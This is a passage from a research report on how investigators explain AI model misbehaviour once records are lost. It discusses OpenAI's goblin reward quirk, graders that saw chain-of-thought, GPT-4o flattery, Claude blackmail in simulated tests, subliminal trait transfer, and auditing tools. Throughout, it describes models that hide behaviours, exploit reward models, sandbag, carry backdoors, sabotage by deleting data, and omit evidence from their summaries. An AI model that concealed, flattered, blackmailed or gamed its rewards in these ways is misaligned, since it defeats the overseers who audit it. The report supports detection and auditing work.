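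This comparison shows that the signal favoured answers containing "goblin", but not whether it favoured the word itself or playful answers that happened to contain it. Training would spread the word in either case, because the algorithm makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely. An investigator could test the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring both versions, but OpenAI does not describe such a test.

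The signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. Staff tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but another change during the same period could have raised both rates. OpenAI's remedy does not show which explanation is correct, because the company both removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

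Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled tests of this kind of transfer on two small open models. They trained 120 versions, one for each combination of model, system prompt and habit, using 15 prompts and four habits. One habit was saying "goblin". For each version they calculated:

narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

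Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits learned under some prompts appeared mostly when those prompts were present. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the habit tended to be, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

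When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to say "goblin" under a playful prompt, the habit stayed fairly confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of about 62 percentage points. They then added an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to answer under the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt. The narrowness of the goblin habit then fell to about 51 points, and that of a sycophantic habit fell from 26 to about 6. To explain why a habit spread beyond one personality, an investigator may therefore need to know what the model learned earlier and in what order. The models in this study learned to say "goblin" from worked examples rather than rewards, so the results support OpenAI's explanation only in outline.

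GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. Staff searched its fine-tuning examples and found many that contained "goblin" and "gremlin", probably written by earlier models. When a playful answer earns a high reward and staff reuse it as a training example, the next model becomes more likely to write the same way. The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of those of frogs were legitimate.

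OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected the model directly as well. The company's account does not separate the two effects. As a stopgap, staff added an instruction about goblins to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex.

### An exercise: removing one record at a time

The following hypothetical exercise takes OpenAI's account as it stands, removes one record or person at a time, and describes what staff would probably have concluded from the rest.

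| What is missing | Step that fails | Explanation that would probably have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic tagged by personality | Staff cannot see that the goblins cluster in Nerdy responses | The model picked up a fashion from the internet |
| Stored rollouts | Staff cannot compare scored attempts at the same task | The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and the model supplies it |
| Reward code and scores | Staff see goblins multiply during training but cannot tell which signal favoured them | Something in the personality training encourages them |
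| Fine-tuning data | Staff cannot find creature words in GPT-5.5's examples | GPT-5.5's goblins have a cause of their own, since it never had the Nerdy personality |
| The researcher who noticed | The November check leaves out both words | The habit began with GPT-5.4 |

The explanation left by missing rollouts is the most dangerous of these because it is partly true. OpenAI says the Nerdy prompt accounts for some of the quirkiness. An investigator who blamed only the prompt would have recommended withdrawing it. OpenAI did withdraw it in mid-March, and goblins then became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The investigator would have taken that drop as confirmation, and the reward signal would have stayed in use.

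Staff could have made up for some of these losses. With the reward code and a saved checkpoint, they could have generated new rollouts and scored them. This would have shown which answers the signal rewarded, but not how the habit grew in the original run. If they had lost the reward code but kept the separate scores each signal gave each rollout, they could still have identified the signal, though they could not have tested it on altered answers. A log of total scores alone would have shown that answers mentioning goblins scored higher, but not which signal was responsible.

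Tagged traffic mostly saved time. Without it, staff could have found the same answer by comparing every reward signal across all the rollouts, but the search would have been larger, and somebody would have had to suspect the rewards first.

The researcher's remark may have mattered less than it seems, because users and staff noticed the creatures independently a few months later. But it gave OpenAI an early measurement, which pointed to changes made around the time of GPT-5.1. If the habit had been dangerous, those months would also have mattered to the people exposed to it.

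The investigation depended on "goblin" being a rare word that software can count. No such word marks a tendency to encourage a hesitant drug user, so an investigator would have to describe the behaviour and have people or another model label the rollouts. Mistakes in the labels would carry over into every comparison.

### OpenAI's scan for graded reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a fault like the one that had exposed Claude models' chains of thought to reward code. Some of OpenAI's graders, which are language models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, had received a model's reasoning along with its output, against company policy. Staff discovered the fault after building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training runs.

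*OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not among them. The faulty grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, compared with about 8 per cent of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

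In its earlier critique of Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the rewards, and said it had heard that people there were working hard to do so. The training records showed that some reasoning had reached the graders anyway, and nobody had to remember the mistake to discover it.

OpenAI then had to work out whether the exposure had changed the models, which was much harder. It shared a draft of its analysis with outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main lines of evidence. First, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Second, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of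 GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure did not change. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose reasoning probably matters more.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the discovery had raised. The reviewer also tentatively estimated a 3 per cent chance that the grading had taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

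Doubt remains partly because the test of the graders was not very sensitive. It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two versions of the grader that did not see the reasoning, with slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. If those two versions disagree 3 per cent of the time, the test could easily miss an extra 1 per cent of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

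The reviewer also worried that penalising rare remarks could teach the model to hide them. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the exposed rollouts, and the grader marks it down only in those cases. Since 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts were exposed, the penalty would apply to about one rollout in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Average scores would barely move, and the general measure of the reasoning could stay the same. But Redwood Research guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens. That fraction would amount to about 150 million tokens, which might be enough to teach the model to leave the remark out.

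OpenAI had tried to answer this sort of objection with experiments that deliberately put pressure on a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received, and the properties staff measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for those properties but pointed out that others might change faster. It suggested repeating the experiments with a model that occasionally mentions misaligned goals.

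Outsiders cannot easily estimate the risk, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing the post. Even so, Redwood Research thought it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

### Why the sycophancy update was harder to explain

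In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users. The company had its records and staff, and the fault was only days old, but OpenAI still could not name a single cause with confidence. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

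OpenAI usually tests changes separately before combining them. An example with invented numbers shows how such tests can miss a fault. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. A flattering answer then loses 0.6 points with one change and 0.2 with two, but gains 0.2 with all three, so training starts to encourage flattery. Staff could test every change alone, and even every pair, without seeing the problem.

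Testing every combination of *n* changes means testing 2ⁿ versions of the model, or 8 for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Investigators could instead train the full update once and then once more without each change in turn, which takes four runs for three changes. In the example, leaving out any one of the three would stop the flattery, so all three would count as root causes. OpenAI mentions no experiment of this kind in its longer post. Ezell and colleagues cite the episode as a case in which the cause "was not obvious even to OpenAI".

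Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a more definite answer, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that staff gathered in a war room on the Monday after the release, examined what had gone into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation is narrower than the one OpenAI published four days after that meeting. Both could be right, since the feedback may have mattered most without being enough by itself. But the newspaper's account doesn't describe a retraining experiment either, and people may have simplified the story as they retold it.

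Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that staff called the April update HH and the version they restored in its place GG. OpenAI kept GG, which dated from late March, to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Comparing HH with GG could therefore show only why HH was worse, and explaining GG's sycophancy would require the records of still earlier versions. In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, an investigator would first have to establish which version the user had been talking to.

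The two accounts differ on what staff knew before the release. OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account suggests that testers had a feeling they could not put into words, as Polanyi would have expected. In the employees' account, staff had identified the fault and the company released the update anyway because users in trials preferred it. If OpenAI still has the messages from that channel, they would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

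### Lost knowledge and knowledge nobody had

Investigators should distinguish knowledge that a company has lost from knowledge that it never had. Someone at OpenAI chose how much weight to give the thumbs-up signal, and presumably had a reason, which the company could lose. Nobody there, by contrast, knew that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins until staff compared the rollouts. If an interviewer had asked the reward's designers what it did, they would have said that it encouraged a playful style, which was true but would not have explained the goblins. Similarly, the workers who made Fogbank did not fully understand why their process worked.

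One way to tell whether an answer has been lost or was never known is to ask whether anyone could have given it on the day the model launched. If so, an investigator should look for that person or their notes. Otherwise, the answer has to come from analysing the records or running new experiments.

Anthropic used new experiments to explain why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in simulated emergencies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why* that the cause was unclear at first, even though the company had only just trained the models. They considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or the habit might have spread from other parts of post-training. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction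 about dangerous AIs.

The researchers tested these ideas mostly by further training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it. A newer model might have recognised the test.

In one experiment, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although they were not specifically about blackmail.

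A remedy can work without revealing the original cause, so these results alone do not show that a gap in training was the cause. Later reinforcement learning provides better evidence. The models kept their improved behaviour throughout it, and even a model without the special training behaved better as it went on. If the rewards had been causing the blackmail, it should have become more common. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act.

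A year after building a model, a company can sometimes discover something about it that nobody knew at the time. Kutasov and colleagues could narrow the possible explanations to three because they knew what Claude 4's training had included and left out.

### Old outputs in new models

An investigator would need earlier models' records to explain GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, as with Mythos Preview's reasoning. If OpenAI had deleted the Nerdy personality's rollouts when it withdrew the personality, staff could still have found creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, but they could not have shown where the habit came from.

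The scan for graded reasoning found no direct exposure in GPT-5.5. But Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so GPT-5.5 may still have learned from the affected models.

Staff could at least search for the word "goblin", but a model can also inherit a trait from text in which no one can see it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment showing this effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not in the right format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Number sequences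 from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies this way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make models misbehave more generally, and then had it solve primary-school mathematics problems. They discarded wrong answers and solutions that showed signs of misbehaviour. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8 per cent of neutral questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. Some of its answers recommended murder, although the mathematics solutions contained nothing similar.

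Reading the training data carefully does not help much. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text described the animal as unpleasant.

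Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the effect. A simplified version starts with a teacher and a student that have identical weights. Training then moves the teacher's weights a small distance in some direction *v*, which gives it the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by an amount proportional to *Jv*. One small step of training to copy the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jv*. The overlap between the two movements is:

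*v* · (*J*ᵀ*Jv*) = ‖*Jv*‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and almost always moves slightly towards it, whatever the text is about. The proof covers only one very small training step, and real training takes many.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who train all of a model's weights. The paper notes that researchers have reliably found the effect when fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, but it studies open models instead because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its procedure.

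Whether a trait can pass between two models also depends on their ancestry. In tests across several GPT models, Cloud and colleagues found that the owl effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the exception and passed preferences to each other, probably because both started from the same weights. The researchers had to rely on reports of this shared origin, although OpenAI's own records would show it. An investigator who finds an old model's outputs in a newer model's training data would need to know both models' starting weights to judge whether a hidden trait could have come with the outputs.

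## Inferring the cause from the weights when records are missing

A developer might keep a retired model's weights but lose its training data and reward code, and the engineers who built it might have left. An investigator would then have little to study except the model itself. Researchers have several methods for studying a model directly, but they developed most of them to find hidden faults in new models before release. An auditor at that stage doesn't know what is wrong, whereas an incident investigator already knows what the model did and wants to know why. A method can therefore be good at finding hidden behaviours but not much help in explaining them.

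| Method | What the investigator needs | What it produces | Where it breaks | Needs the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural probing | A working copy of the model | Patterns in what the model does | Nobody thinks of the right prompt | No |
| Brief retraining | The weights and examples of the suspected behaviour | A sign of whether the model already had the tendency | The investigator must first guess the behaviour | No |
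| Reading internal features | The weights | Concepts active while the model answers | The output is noisy and hard to interpret | No |
| Model diffing | The model and a close relative | What changed between the two | Broad, mixed training leaves little trace | No |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | A ranking of training examples by their effect | The calculation is approximate | Yes |
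| Text matching | The model's output and the training data | Passages that share exact wording | Small changes of wording hide the source | Yes |

### Testing how the model behaves

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator can find out by prompting. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it when asked. Two methods of implanting each behaviour and two of training for concealment produced 56 models. An AI agent then examined each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

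The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and the most effective tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, another model wrote the beginnings of many varied texts, and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format.

A similar tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting. When these models invented a user, they often produced one who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The invented users reflected the conversations in the model's training data, so this tool can help recover information about lost training data as well as behaviour.

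Prompting won't reveal a behaviour if nobody thinks of the situation that triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by briefly training a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't.

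They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5 per cent of the weights in a small add-on produced 64 per cent of the effect of training all the add-on's weights. The same treatment produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched the model extensively and found neither behaviour.

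Having to guess the behaviour in advance is a serious drawback for an auditor, but it matters less after an incident, when the complaint describes the behaviour. If the logs have expired, the method could help show whether the model was prone to what the user alleges. However, Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs a comparison model or behaviour to show what normal learning looks like.

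### Reading internal features

As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Researchers have built tools to translate these into a readable form. A sparse autoencoder, for example, splits them into features that ideally each represent one concept. In AuditBench, some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the models and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government.

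The agent did not always use such clues well. Other models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An investigator who already knew about the cheating would probably have used the same features better.

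Newer tools express a model's activations in words. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the Jacobian lens estimates how strongly an activation will promote each word in the model's output. The lens mostly works one token at a time, and in the last layers it reveals little beyond what the model is about to write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

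How well these methods work depends heavily on how developers trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the weaker concealment training. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded on these models 51.3 per cent of the time. On models that had learned from example conversations and gone through the stronger concealment training, the figure was only 22.2 per cent, and the agent did worse with most tools than with chat alone. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that training methods strongly affect how easily researchers can interpret an implanted behaviour. An investigator without training records would not know which kind of model they had, and so could not tell how much weight to give a failure to find anything.

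### Comparing the model with a relative

Model diffing compares two related models, usually the same model before and after a stage of training, to find what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on the opening tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, averaged the differences and translated the result into words. They also added the average difference back into the fine-tuned model as it wrote, which exaggerated what it had learned. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking then put recipes into unrelated answers.

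An AI agent with these results and five further prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

These were easy cases, because every training example was about the same subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents mostly failed. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for real ones. A chatbot like GPT-4o goes through broad post-training, so its developer should not expect a diff to replace the lost records.

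Diffing can also expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on a small open model. The best method, which used the difference in weights, returned a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings, though no method worked on every backdoor.

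They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The diff had therefore shown that the model had learned to detect the trigger, but not whether it responded harmfully.

If the public can still query two versions of a model, outsiders can compare them without the weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads both versions' answers to many prompts, groups the differences and states them in the form "Model A does X more". With any kind of diffing, what the investigator can find depends on which related model they choose for the comparison. Comparing OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o with the version it replaced would not reveal any flattery the two had in common.

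### Tracing an answer to the training data

If the training data survive, an investigator can try to find the examples behind an answer. The simplest method is to search the data for wording that also appears in the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens of training text. The search doesn't need the weights, so it could work on a saved transcript from a model that the developer has deleted.

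Word-for-word matching fails when the model changes its source slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked on snippets of seven tokens but did poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Even a perfect match would explain only where the wording came from, and a behavior such as a chatbot's readiness to answer a question about drugs probably does not come from any one passage.

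Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer, even if the two share no wording. In principle, an investigator could remove one example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but that would take a full training run for every example. Influence functions approximate the result with a formula:

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the answer under investigation. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇*L* is its gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. *H* is the Hessian, which shows how the gradient changes as the weights change. Without *H*, an example scores highly when learning it would move the weights in the same direction as learning the answer. Including *H* corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some weight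 changes than to others. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples that score highly are the right ones. They trained small models with and without the sentences that could teach a particular grammar rule or fact, and confirmed that the models trained without them did worse. They then used three versions of the method to try to find those sentences.

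For one rule, about sentences beginning "there are", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring examples were of the right kind in the model trained on the most text. For words like "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent in the same model, although a simple keyword search found the right examples every time. The method did significantly better on these words in models trained on less text. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top examples for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two places.

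Sindlinger and colleagues point out that many of the other examples were still indirectly relevant. But to be sure that a particular dataset was to blame, an investigator would have to retrain the model without it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a similar study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its results by retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest models were trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, so it is unclear how well their results apply to large chatbots.

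### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which predict what people will prefer, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four auditing teams discovered the hidden objective.

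This game resembles an incident investigation more than AuditBench does, because the objective explained many separate oddities. Other researchers have built an open replica of the model, and its training shows how a hidden objective can get into the weights. They trained it on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then used preference training to discourage it from revealing the objective. The replica has 52 known habits that exploit supposed biases in reward models.

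Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single AI agent won the same game 13 per cent of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42 per cent of the time. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop them. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, so the agents would have lost one of their two most useful tools without the data.

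Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, that made the copies report their behaviours. An investigator can attach the adapter to another model fine-tuned from the same base to try to make it describe what it learned. On AuditBench, an agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool in their comparison. The advantage may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their best prompting tool.

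Shenoy and colleagues asked the replica 100 general questions. Its answers revealed 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and two without it, but none mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An investigator with only these answers would have known some of the habits but not the objective that connected them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier auditing game, which used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to avoid detection. A human auditor correctly told these apart from two harmless models within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts that an AI agent had generated from each model. The agent's own reports exposed only one saboteur. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent left it out when summarising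 thousands of conversations. An investigator who relies on an AI's summary of a retired model should therefore also read the most suspicious transcripts.

### Several histories behind one behaviour

Different training histories can produce the same behaviour, so an investigator may learn what a model does without learning which decision caused it. In an extreme case, different data can produce identical weights. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its loss on a number *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)², so the gradient is *w* − *x*. Training on 1 and 3 together gives an average gradient of *w* − 2, and so does training on 2 and 2. If both runs start from the same weight, they will have the same weight after every step, and nobody could tell from it which numbers the model had trained on.

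Computer scientists studied this problem because companies may have to prove that they have removed someone's data from a model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that two datasets are "forgeable" if batches from one can replace batches from the other during training and produce the same weights, within a small error. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if the error is zero, the two datasets can produce exactly the same set of models. Real datasets for large models are unlikely to match this closely. More often, two training histories leave different weights, but nobody knows how to interpret the difference.

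Investigators can sometimes infer from a model's weights which training data caused its behavior. Minder and colleagues examined models that had each become generally misaligned after training on one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or extreme sports). A harmful answer to an unrelated question might not reveal which kind was responsible. But comparing one model before and after training on risky financial advice produced the words "stocks", "options" and "investments", which pointed to the source.

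They got a more worrying result with a model that had acquired a love of cats from sequences of numbers, by the same hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues had shown with owls. The agent correctly reported the love of cats and received full marks, but it also described the model as fine-tuned on "cat- and pet-centered content", when the training data contained only numbers. An investigator who believed this would search the data for documents about cats and find none.

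In a hypothetical case, a retired chatbot praises users who say they plan to stop taking prescribed medicine in 40 per cent of re-runs. One possible cause is that developers rewarded answers that users liked, and users liked being agreed with. Another is that the rewards were sound, but staff fine-tuned the chatbot on conversations written by an older model that flattered its users. Evidence that distinguishes these causes would help, because the developer would need to change the reward in the first case and remove the conversations in the second.

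| Evidence | If the reward was responsible | If the old conversations were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Re-runs of the conversation | Praise in about 40 per cent | Praise in about 40 per cent |
| Internal features | Concepts related to approval | Concepts related to approval |
| Diff with the pretrained model | Words of praise | Words of praise, perhaps with traces of the older model's style |
| Fine-tuning conversations | Mostly sensible advice | Many examples of praise for bad plans |
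| Reward code, run on pairs of answers | Higher scores for flattery | No consistent preference |
| Checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | Rarely praises bad plans | Often praises bad plans |

The investigator can weigh each piece of evidence with Bayes' rule, where *P* means probability:

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | reward responsible) / *P*(evidence | conversations responsible)

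The re-runs would give the same result under either history, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however many times the investigator runs the model. Suppose the investigator then finds the reward code, and it favours flattery. If the chance of this was 90 per cent under the first history and 5 per cent under the second, the fraction is 18. An investigator who had thought the histories equally likely should now put the odds at 18 to 1 that the reward was responsible. In a real case, both causes might have contributed.

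### Whether old models become easier to explain

An old model may become easier to explain with time, even as people forget details about it, because its stored weights do not change and researchers keep finding better ways to study them. AuditBench gives some evidence for this because its models have stayed the same since their release. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which appeared only two months after the AuditBench paper, describes a new way of adjusting a model's activations to make it more honest. With this tool, an agent found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models trained on documents, compared with 35 to 39 per cent with the benchmark's original tool of the same kind.

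These models were the easier half of the benchmark, and researchers testing new tools on it already know the models' hidden behaviours. There has also been progress on harder cases. In a 2025 game run by the UK AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A few months later, Shenoy and colleagues found that with their adapter, two of these models reported such behaviour in 33 per cent of answers, compared with about 16 per cent for similar models without it. The difference is a useful warning sign, but the answers did not correctly describe what the models were doing. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the training of such adapters by averaging the weights of fine-tuned models to create extra examples, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

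New tools may also reduce the need for some records. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents using its tool can find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without its training data. In 2025, searching that kind of data had been important to winning Anthropic's auditing game.

The "SolidGoldMagikarp" tokens are an example of a problem that was explained late. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and a co-author described strings, known as glitch tokens (LessWrong, *Glitch Tokens*), that made language models behave oddly. Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to developers creating the tokenizer separately from training the model. A string can then have its own token but rarely appear in the training text, so the model never learns how to handle it. Land and Bartolo look for such tokens by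 combining evidence from the tokenizer, the weights and the model's answers to prompts.

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a later blog post, traces almost all of the listed tokens to their sources. The work took a few days and used GPT-2, years after OpenAI had released it. It required no help from anyone who had trained the model, but it did require OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Outsiders could recreate the data because OpenAI had collected it from web pages linked on Reddit. They could not recreate a company's private reward signals or its instructions to human raters this way.

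Better tools can therefore recover more from the weights, but not a reason that never affected them. If Anthropic's staff had left without explaining why they released the version of Mythos 5 that lacked training in accepting failure, no examination of that version would reveal that employees had found it more usable. Since people's memories will get worse and the tools will probably get better, an investigator who is short of time should interview the builders first. The investigator can examine the weights later, as long as the developer keeps them along with the base model and other related models that many of these methods need.

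## What model cards and system cards preserve

Anyone can read a developer's model cards and system cards, but an outsider needs the developer's help to interview its staff, run a withdrawn model or search its training records. Developers write these cards mostly for people deciding whether and how to use the model, which limits what an investigator can learn from them.

### What the documents are for

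*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one or two pages. The nine suggested sections cover details of the model, its intended use, factors that affect its performance (such as lighting or a person's skin type), metrics, evaluation data, training data, test results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card gives separate test results for each group of people because commercial face-recognition systems had failed more often for some groups, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use.

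A model card's main purpose is to help people choose a suitable model and avoid using one where it will work badly. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model might use its card to "pursue remedies", which is the closest their proposal comes to incident investigation.

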